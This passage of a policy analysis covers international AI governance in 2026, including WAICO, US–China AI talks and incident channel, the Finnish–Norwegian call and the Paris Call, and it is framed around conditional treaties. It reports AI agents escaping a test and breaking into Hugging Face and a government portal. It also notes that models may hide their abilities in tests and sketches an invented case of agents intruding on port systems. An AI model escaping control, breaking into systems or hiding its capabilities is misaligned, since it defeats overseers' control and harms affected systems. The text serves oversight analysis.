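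When Chinese leaders speak about limits, they generally mean keeping AI controllable as it advances. According to Caixin's summary, Xi promised to balance development and security through better laws, standards and ethical guidelines, so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. That is a standard for developers to maintain, and a conditional treaty specifies what happens if they fail. The two are compatible, but a government can sincerely support the standard without having considered what should follow a failure.

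Access is not the only principle guiding Chinese policy. By late October 2026 China had introduced AI export controls of its own, although Concordia concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. A government that restricts some AI exports has accepted that wider access can sometimes be too dangerous or too costly, and a discussion about limits could start from there.

The reason so little of this concern reached WAICO is less clear. China may have written the agreement for governments that wanted technology, and may have seen no advantage in asking them to worry about systems they do not have. Or it may prefer to discuss the gravest risks with the United States, the only other country that builds comparable systems, through the AI dialogue announced in September. The second explanation would be more promising for a conditional treaty, because the two countries could agree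 on a text first and later open it to others.

### A future home for safety rules or a rival to them

One reason for hope about WAICO is that it will have a permanent staff, a budget and rules for making decisions. According to SESEC, its Council may grant observer status to non-members, so American or European officials could attend without their governments joining. Iran has already proposed a department for AI ethics, at a meeting in Beijing that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit. An Iranian official said that some other members liked the idea. Creating a department for testing models would require the same kind of decision as creating one for ethics.

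Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO could modestly improve safety by encouraging more rigorous testing of some leading Chinese models. Studies have found that their safeguards are easier to bypass through prompting than those of comparable Western models, she writes, and they are spreading quickly because they are cheap and have few restrictions. Better testing would therefore benefit many users. Common tests are also the part of a conditional treaty that takes longest to develop.

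Supporters of this view could point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It began work in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 it became the body that checks whether states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build them. An organisation that offers technology can therefore end up verifying limits on it, and the offer may even help, because states accept inspections in return. But unlike WAICO so far, the IAEA had safeguards in its founding statute and both superpowers as members.

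Others see the organization as an instrument of Chinese influence. Caster calls it part of a strategy of building parallel institutions, led by Beijing, that train officials, set standards and gradually determine what counts as good practice. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, and leaves open whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards. Blablová suspects that it mostly groups together projects China was already running with individual countries. She says it may do more to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN and new markets for its AI models than to write rules.

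The evidence from the first months fits this second view better. SESEC lists WAICO's three work priorities as building skills, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's role. The list includes neither safety nor the guidelines that Ma Zhaoxu had said would come first. Iran's representatives in Beijing spoke mainly about affordable access, technological restrictions and military uses of AI, although WAICO's remit covers only civilian uses.

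This does not show that WAICO has drawn attention away from safety rules. It could have done so only if its members had been working on such rules elsewhere, and of them only Kenya and Indonesia took part in the Seoul pledge. Members can also still take part in the UN Dialogue. The more plausible drawback is that China's own diplomats spent a year recruiting members for an organisation without a trigger, and that China can now answer requests for stronger international rules by inviting the other side to join.

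In November 2026, before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, wrote that China welcomed other countries, including the United States, to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* notes that WAICO is widely seen as a competitor to Pax Silica, Trump's initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI against China. If the United States accepted, the two governments that a conditional treaty needs most would sit on one Council. But the United States would have one vote among 39 and, on Magliveras's account, no veto, in an organisation based in Shanghai. It is unlikely to accept those terms, given that it voted against even the appointment of the UN's scientists.

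## United States opposition and the incident channel with China

The Trump administration rejects AI rules made by international bodies, whether they meet in Shanghai or New York. In autumn 2026 it accepted two looser arrangements: a White House accord, signed by the leaders of six technology companies, on checking their own systems, and an agreement with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither sets a capability threshold or requires anyone to stop training.

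Most of the American arguments concern who would make the rules, so they apply only partly to a treaty that the United States and China could negotiate between themselves.

### The case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said at the UN in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that a good future with AI depended on the independence and sovereignty of nations, not on bureaucratic management.

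Trump has put more weight on innovation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and refusing to permit rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.)

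The third argument is that the United States must keep its lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the country was ahead and "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He presented the lead as a safety measure, claiming that any AI attack came from Chinese models and that the best defence was therefore for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. His claim omits the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out.

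Officials also distrust the bodies that would govern AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape technical standards for surveillance. The United States voted against appointing the UN's Scientific Panel out of the same distrust.

The sovereignty objection is stronger against a global regulator than against a conditional treaty. A state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and under the Observatory's provisions an American institute would test American models. Washington would still have to tolerate some inspections and, what might be harder, accept a Chinese institute's verdicts on Chinese companies.

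Whether the United States would lose its lead under a treaty depends on who the treaty requires to stop training. If only Alder has to stop, its Chinese competitor can keep training until it has nearly caught up. If both countries have to stop together, the United States keeps its lead and China has more reason to object.

The United States had made more use of the UN two years earlier. Under Joe Biden, it led a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

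That clause is closer to a red line than to a trigger. The resolution covered only civilian AI and was not binding. So the main change since 2024 is in Washington's willingness to work through the UN. The resolution is not evidence that Biden's government would have accepted a conditional halt, although two months later it joined the Seoul pledge to look for risk thresholds.

Some American politicians want far more than either administration offered. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote in a November 2026 post that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. Her party had just done well in the midterm elections, but her post does not commit the party to a pause.

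### What Washington accepts from companies

The administration has moved towards some oversight at home. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on reviewing "covered frontier models" before their public release. According to PPC Land (2026), an earlier draft set a 90-day review period, but after industry objected, the signed version cut it to 30 days. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

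A thirty-day review before release might be long enough to find out whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it comes after most of the training, when the company may already be using the model to build the next one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company undertakes to:

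1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
4. assign an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

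These duties apply at all times to companies that train and deploy frontier models, whatever level of capability the models have reached. A company must watch for dangerous abilities during training, but if it finds one, the only stated consequence is that the board committee must see that "any issues identified are remediated". Alder could respond to its model's 27 completed projects by adding a firewall and then continue training.

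At least five of the six companies had promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which include both a threshold and a duty to stop. The Accord, which the American government obtained from the same companies, includes neither, though it does not cancel the earlier promise.

The Accord goes further on outside scrutiny than the Seoul commitments, which left it to the companies' judgement. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company will presumably hire its own auditor. The auditors are to determine whether the controls operate as intended, so they could truthfully report that everything worked at a laboratory whose model was too dangerous to develop further.

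Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it has no legal force, though its text allows for its measures to become law later. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the terms of the day were to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

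Trump signed an order the same day that might matter more in the long run. It required officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. If Congress attached duties to the definition, it could become a trigger, as the one in the EU's AI Act did. But it will be useless as a threshold if it covers everything that people now call AI.

### What the two governments agreed in September

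American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

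Their accounts agree on the substance but use different names for the talks. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits in the dialogue, with the next round in November, and would also establish the channel. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry kept to "China-US AI Dialogue", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes.

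The American account also described the channel as a way to help calm serious incidents, but gave no date for opening it. The Greek technology site InfoCom observed that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify a message or what information each side would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

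Bessent gave a little more detail about the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. It would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As described, the channel would allow warnings but not require them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

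Suppose agents running on Alder 5 get into the control systems of a Chinese port. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American servers, and it looks to Beijing like an attack by the American government. If Washington sent a message that a company's agents had escaped from a test, and Beijing believed it, that might prevent retaliation. But Washington has not publicly promised to send such a message, and it may not know what happened unless Alder tells it. China has not promised to hold back after a warning, and Alder may continue training throughout.

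An incident channel between the United States and China could be valuable even if it imposed no duties on either government. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction", since neither government has a clear way to assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents is not deliberate. He is concerned about a war that starts by mistake, while a conditional treaty is meant to prevent the loss of control over AI that would come before such a war.

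Bessent did not say in his speech whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). United Daily News reported that the two governments then set 27 November as the date of the next dialogue and were still preparing for it through the trade consultations. Whether the meeting took place remains unconfirmed.

The link to trade gives the AI talks senior officials and a regular schedule, which most of the UN's work on AI can't count on. The link also exposes the talks to disputes about soybeans and tariffs. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, either side could cancel the next AI dialogue in protest.

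### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not propose a response if a developer failed to keep AI under human control.

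The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, points out that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. The new understanding, if China shares it, extends Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

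The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI would be a red line, and it covers a subject that both the UN Dialogue and WAICO exclude. But neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Requiring an officer to approve an air strike would also not address AI agents that escape from a company's laboratory.

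Trump made the broadest claim at a press conference on 20 November, when he said that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, and noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

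His remarks to Fox News after the summit show his limits more clearly. In the interview, which Frudd quotes, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A halt to frontier training would probably destroy that much value, since investors have valued the leading AI companies on the expectation that their models will keep improving. A conditional treaty might not do so when it was signed, if investors thought the trigger was remote. But their view would change as models approached the threshold, and the pressure on Washington to withdraw would grow just as the treaty's restrictions were about to apply.

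Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thought the United States was looking for a model in which the two countries manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. His reading fits the American record that autumn well. It also suggests that Washington could accept a conditional treaty's warnings and shared tests, which would require little of it, more readily than a halt, which would put its advantage at risk.

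### Is the channel a first step towards a conditional agreement?

The best case for thinking so is that the channel already resembles a very small conditional agreement, in which one government tells the other when a condition is met. For this to work, officials would have to define a serious incident, appoint someone to recognise one and learn to trust each other's reports. A treaty with a halt would need all of these too, and two rivals will find them easier to work out when neither has to stop anything.

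Nuclear safety offers an encouraging precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, but does not require it to close any reactors. In 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which a government should urgently improve an unsafe plant and, if this proves impossible, plan to shut it down. The language is soft and each government judges its own plants, but states added this conditional duty to shut down unsafe plants within eight years of adopting the duty to notify.

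However, a capability trigger can apply before any incident has occurred. When Alder 5 completes 27 of its 50 projects, nobody has lost any data and no port has closed. That result is enough to start the procedure that may lead to a halt under a capability threshold, but it would give neither government a reason to send a message through the incident channel. The nuclear precedent also began with an accident that the world survived. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they might not have eight years to write a second agreement.

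Both governments also have reasons not to report an incident. A government that reports one admits that its leading company cannot control its own product, and may reveal how advanced that product is. Washington and Beijing might both prefer to wait and hope that the other never finds out. Hotlines between them have not always worked either. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

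Incidents have some advantages as triggers. A model may hide its abilities in a test, as the UN's Scientific Panel warned, but it can't easily hide a break-in from the company whose servers it has damaged, and that company can report the break-in without access to the developer's laboratory. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times, so foreign governments will sometimes hold evidence of their own. A treaty could require a developer to suspend training after a serious escape until an institute had examined the model. The suspension wouldn't prevent the first incident, but it might come before a worse one.

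The two kinds of trigger could therefore work together, with capability tests identifying risks before they lead to an incident and incident reports revealing risks the tests missed. The September arrangement is a start on incident reporting only. If the two governments also agreed to notify each other whenever a model passed an agreed level in testing, the channel would have a capability trigger. That trigger would only require them to send a message, though a duty to pause could be added later.

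For this reason the dialogue is a more promising start than the channel. Bessent said he expected it to cover best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and agreeing on tests would bring the governments closer to agreeing on a threshold. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from comparing methods to discussing obligations, though his proposal concerns release, not training.

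Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubts the talks will get much further. In The Straits Times he called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident of the American lead. If so, the talks could end once China began to catch up, when each government would most need to know what the other's models could do.

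## Leaders' calls of autumn 2026: the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, two days before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington, leaders of 20 other states and the European Commission issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. This links a threshold to government action, which the declarations of the AI summits never did. But the only action would be a meeting, and the leaders did not set a threshold or name anyone to announce that a model had crossed it.

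Seven weeks later Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call, which AI companies signed alongside governments. Developers promise more in it, including ways to interrupt their models, but press accounts mention no capability threshold.

### How the Finnish–Norwegian call came about

Three months earlier, on 17 June 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told G7 leaders meeting in France that the world needed an "international forum". The forum would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). The institution in the Call has nearly the same functions. The main addition is that thresholds would determine when states meet.

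By September people in the industry were more worried about the speed of AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10%. Within days Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

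Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre told the newspaper VG that he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland had launched the initiative in response to concerns from AI companies, according to A News. The leaders also mention recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Executives have a commercial reason to want governments involved, because a company loses less under a rule that applies to everyone than by slowing down alone. But the Call contains no such rule. The leaders cite the warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks but, as The Straits Times noted, do not ask for a slowdown. Støre went a little further in the accompanying press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). He said that development of the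 most advanced models had to proceed at a pace that lets people keep control of it, but none of the three requests includes that condition.

### The requests to companies and governments

The full text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It is less than a page long and opens with AI's potential to improve lives and strengthen economies. The leaders then state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that people must develop and use it in line with international law. This standard applies to all AI at all times, much like the one Xi supports, and the leaders do not attach a consequence to breaking it.

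The leaders first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because only a government can require a company to test, and the leaders don't ask governments to do so. Evaluators should get "sufficient access to assess risks", which is vaguer than the Observatory's grey or white box access and could let a company decide what is sufficient.

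Testing before deployment, like the American review before release, comes late in development. A developer could comply fully with the first request and still have an accident during training, as OpenAI did.

The second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Incident reports would reach more countries this way than through the channel that the United States and China announced four days later. The part about access may have made the Call easier to sign for Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which had all signed the WAICO agreement in July. However, the Call promises them help in judging AI rather than in obtaining it, which is what WAICO promises.

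### A threshold that leads to a meeting

Only the third request resembles a conditional treaty. It asks UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

"Explore creating" is about as weak as a request for an institution can be, since a government could satisfy it with a working paper. Stubb was firmer in the press release, encouraging UN members to act so that such institutions would exist. The proposed functions are more ambitious. They include verification, which is the hardest part of any AI treaty to agree on, and 20 governments accepted the word. However, an institution that enables verification might only set out methods for national institutes to use.

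The leaders chose capability, rather than compute or incidents, as the trigger for action, but they give no example of a capability and specify no level. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the technical thresholds. The ministers in Seoul were more specific in 2024, when they described models that help with biological weapons or evade human oversight.

The leaders also do not name anyone to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The new institution is the obvious candidate because it would set the standards, but it might depend on the American institute for information about an American model.

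States would then have to meet, or at least be invited to. In the invented case, Alder 5 completes 27 of the 50 research projects and the institution calls governments together. They can hear and debate the testers' findings while Alder continues training. If governments want a halt, they have to negotiate one from the beginning, with the model already built and its owner lobbying against them. Barten wanted the rules in place beforehand to avoid this.

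A duty to meet can still be useful. NATO has had one since 1949. Under Article 4 of its founding treaty, members consult whenever any one of them believes its security is under threat, and that member's opinion is enough. States accept such a loose trigger because consultation demands little of them. The Call's institution could use the same rule, so that China could demand a meeting about Alder 5 on suspicion alone. No American government would accept that rule if the result were a compulsory halt. The more a treaty requires after the trigger, the more its parties will argue over what counts as a trigger and who may declare it.

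Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The comparison is generous to the Call, because the IAEA works with published quantities. For example, it treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Its inspectors check declared material against records, and if a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. An AI institution would have to create a comparable threshold, and a model's abilities are much harder to measure than an amount of plutonium.

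The IAEA's experience also shows how slowly a meeting can lead to action. Its board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and imposed its first sanctions in December, after Iran refused. The Council could act only because it has binding powers, which the leaders did not request for their institution.

Like other leaders' statements, the Call itself binds nobody.

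### Who signed, and what followed

The original signatories were 22 leaders:

- **Nordic and Baltic states:** Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (president and prime minister of Finland), Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Kristen Michal (Estonia) and Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia)
- **Elsewhere in Europe:** Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (the Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Maia Sandu (Moldova) and Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission)
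- **Africa:** William Ruto (Kenya) and Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa)
- **The Middle East and Central Asia:** Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) and Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan)
- **Asia-Pacific and North America:** Anthony Albanese (Australia), Lawrence Wong (Singapore) and Mark Carney (Canada)

Nine of the 20 states had also pledged at Seoul to identify risk thresholds. Kenya is the only country that joined the Seoul pledge, WAICO and the Call, so it has accepted both China's emphasis on access and the idea that some capabilities need watching.

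The United States, China, Britain, France and India were not among the original signatories. The Call remained open to other leaders, and the total may have reached 32 states and the Commission by 20 November, but that figure is unconfirmed. Any later signatures by France, Britain or India, and any follow-up meeting or draft statute, are also unconfirmed.

António Guterres endorsed the Call on the day it appeared. In a post reproduced by Asianet Newsable (2026), he welcomed Stubb's and Støre's leadership and repeated the third request almost word for word, including its provision for convening states when models cross capability thresholds. His support gave the wording a standing at the UN that it had lacked as the idea of two Nordic governments, but a secretary-general cannot commit any member state, and his term was due to end in December. The day after Guterres's post, Trump told the General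 Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Canada's behaviour that week shows that a government can join a call of this kind without committing to much. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that Carney had recently spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But when reporters asked Canada's AI minister whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation on chatbots and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

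### The Paris Call

Macron's initiative began with the G7 meeting where Altman had spoken. The Trump administration had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He urged Washington to share its best AI with other democracies and wanted to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, said of the lunch, "I think the consensus was we need something."

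On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, according to the French presidency's statement, as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security.

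Only some of those who attended signed, and the Canadian prime minister's office named six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Some press reports also list Japan, which is not among the six. All six except France had already signed the Finnish–Norwegian call. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists the ten companies from the same announcement: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero.

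The number of signatories grew later in November. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX. This is the best figure for the end of the month because he hosts the initiative. But he was counting leaders, so the number of states could be 17 if two leaders of one country signed, as Finland's did in September. The names of those who joined after 9 November are unconfirmed.

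The signatories make three commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, building on an existing international network of AI institutes. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and look for ways people could lose control of it. Developers and governments would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. The second is better early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. The signatories will study whether this needs a separate international mechanism.

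Under the third commitment, on responsibility, developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders test them, and set up ways to interrupt the models' operation. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, and they plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The interruption mechanism is the closest thing to a duty to stop, but accounts of it differ. ABC Color describes a commitment to have such a mechanism, while BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that companies committed to shutting down their systems "when things go awry". The difference matters because a mechanism is of limited use if nobody has agreed when to use it. Even in BetaKit's stronger version, something has to go wrong first, and the company presumably judges whether it has. Shutting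 down a running model also doesn't prevent its developer from training the next one.

The Paris Call therefore answers the four questions differently from the September text. Serious incidents prompt action, and none of the accounts mentions a capability threshold. Each company and government would decide for itself what counts as a serious incident, unless the common framework later sets a standard. They would then warn one another. If Alder 5 completed 27 projects, Alder might have to publish the score in the repository, where Chinese officials could read it, but nobody would have to stop anything or attend a meeting.

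Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as non-binding, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement included no timetable or sanctions.

The presidency claimed that this was the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That overlooks the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which more companies accepted a duty to stop, including Google and Meta, which did not sign at the launch in Paris. The declaration is new in that both governments and developers signed it, so each can complain publicly when the other does not keep its commitments.

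### Signing as a condition of market access

In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron also argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in participating markets. This requirement would give the voluntary text some force. Governments could impose it without a treaty or the consent of Washington and Beijing, because each government can set conditions for products sold on its own territory.

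States have used trade like this before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its parties to ban imports of those chemicals from countries that had not joined, so those countries lost customers. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to meet some duties before selling general-purpose models in Europe, so for EU members the proposal would mostly add pressure on companies to cooperate elsewhere.

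The weak point of Macron's condition is what companies would have to do to gain access to markets. Customs officers could recognise a banned chemical, but principles such as responsibility and accountability are open to interpretation, and a company could agree to them without changing anything it does. Before governments could apply the condition, they would need the common evaluation framework and somebody to decide whether a company had met it. If the framework included a capability threshold, governments could close their markets to any developer that kept training beyond it. That would be a kind of conditional agreement, enforced by the countries that buy AI instead of those where companies build it.

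Like the AI Act, Macron's condition would miss a developer that keeps a powerful model in its own laboratory and sells nothing. It would also work only if companies need the market more than buyers need their models. In June Macron pleaded with the United States not to withhold its models from France. A government that fears losing access to the best AI will find it hard to threaten to refuse that AI, particularly if its own industry would fall behind while it waited for the company to give in.

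Several governments also fund companies they would have to judge. Global News reports that Carney had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere when he and the company signed the Paris Call. France similarly favours Mistral. These governments might set entry conditions that their favoured company can easily meet.

### The case for asking for more

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the leaders' concern in September but not their remedy. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wrote that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to:

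1. license AI companies, which would have to guarantee before development and again before release that their systems are safe and controllable;
2. make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant;
3. halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
4. exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from their markets.

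Two months later, Macron adopted something like the fourth demand, but with principles instead of safety requirements. The third demand concerns much the same capability that triggers scrutiny in the Alder example, but Aguirre treats it as a red line and would have governments forbid companies to develop it. Under the Call, governments would meet only once a model had it. On 28 September, Aguirre's colleague Mark Brakel replied to the Call in a statement whose title called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

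Two days after the Call, Andrea Miotti, who drafted the 2023 treaty and heads the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). MIRI's researchers raise much the same objection to conditional treaties. The objection is stronger against the Call, because its signatories would have no agreed response when the warning shot came.

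Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the Paris Call, but that voluntary promises don't work without regulators to follow them up. His solution doesn't require a treaty, because Canada could turn most of the companies' commitments into law by itself.

Supporters favour modest wording mainly because more governments can accept it. Wong wrote that Singapore had signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards need international cooperation. According to The Straits Times, he wanted practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries. After the Paris meeting, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. She would not have supported a text with a fixed threshold and a compulsory halt.

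France has an encouraging precedent for this approach. In 2018 Macron launched an earlier Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, which was also voluntary and open to companies. The Trump administration declined to sign it, but the Biden administration joined three years later. An open text lets a government sign when its policy changes. However, the 2018 call did not stop states from attacking one another's networks, and a three-year delay would be long if the people who warned in September are right about the end of the decade.

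How much modest wording helps depends on why the missing governments have not signed. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration in February, which was even milder and proposed no new institution. This suggests that it objects more to the institution than to the subject. It was not among the first signatories of the Paris Call, although the text only promised to study a new mechanism and Bessent attended the meeting. China did not sign either call at its launch, and it had little reason to join the Paris Call given Macron's hopes of keeping advanced AI from authoritarian regimes.

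If the United States and China will not sign even a vague text, keeping the Call vague has not gained the support of the two governments that a conditional treaty needs most. The Call's sponsors might lose a few signatories by naming a capability, a level of that capability and a body to test for it, but other governments would then have a definite proposal to accept, amend or refuse.

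## The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, two days after Finland and Norway launched their call, the UN Security Council met to discuss the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. If a conditional treaty's trigger were met, the Council would have more power to act than any other international body, because it can meet within hours and issue orders that all 193 UN members must follow. But any of its five permanent members can veto an order, including the United States and China, whose companies would most often have to stop training.

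The heads of three AI companies and a scientist briefed the Council. Between them they asked for common tests, shared incident reports and verification. The United States rejected any move towards global governance, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

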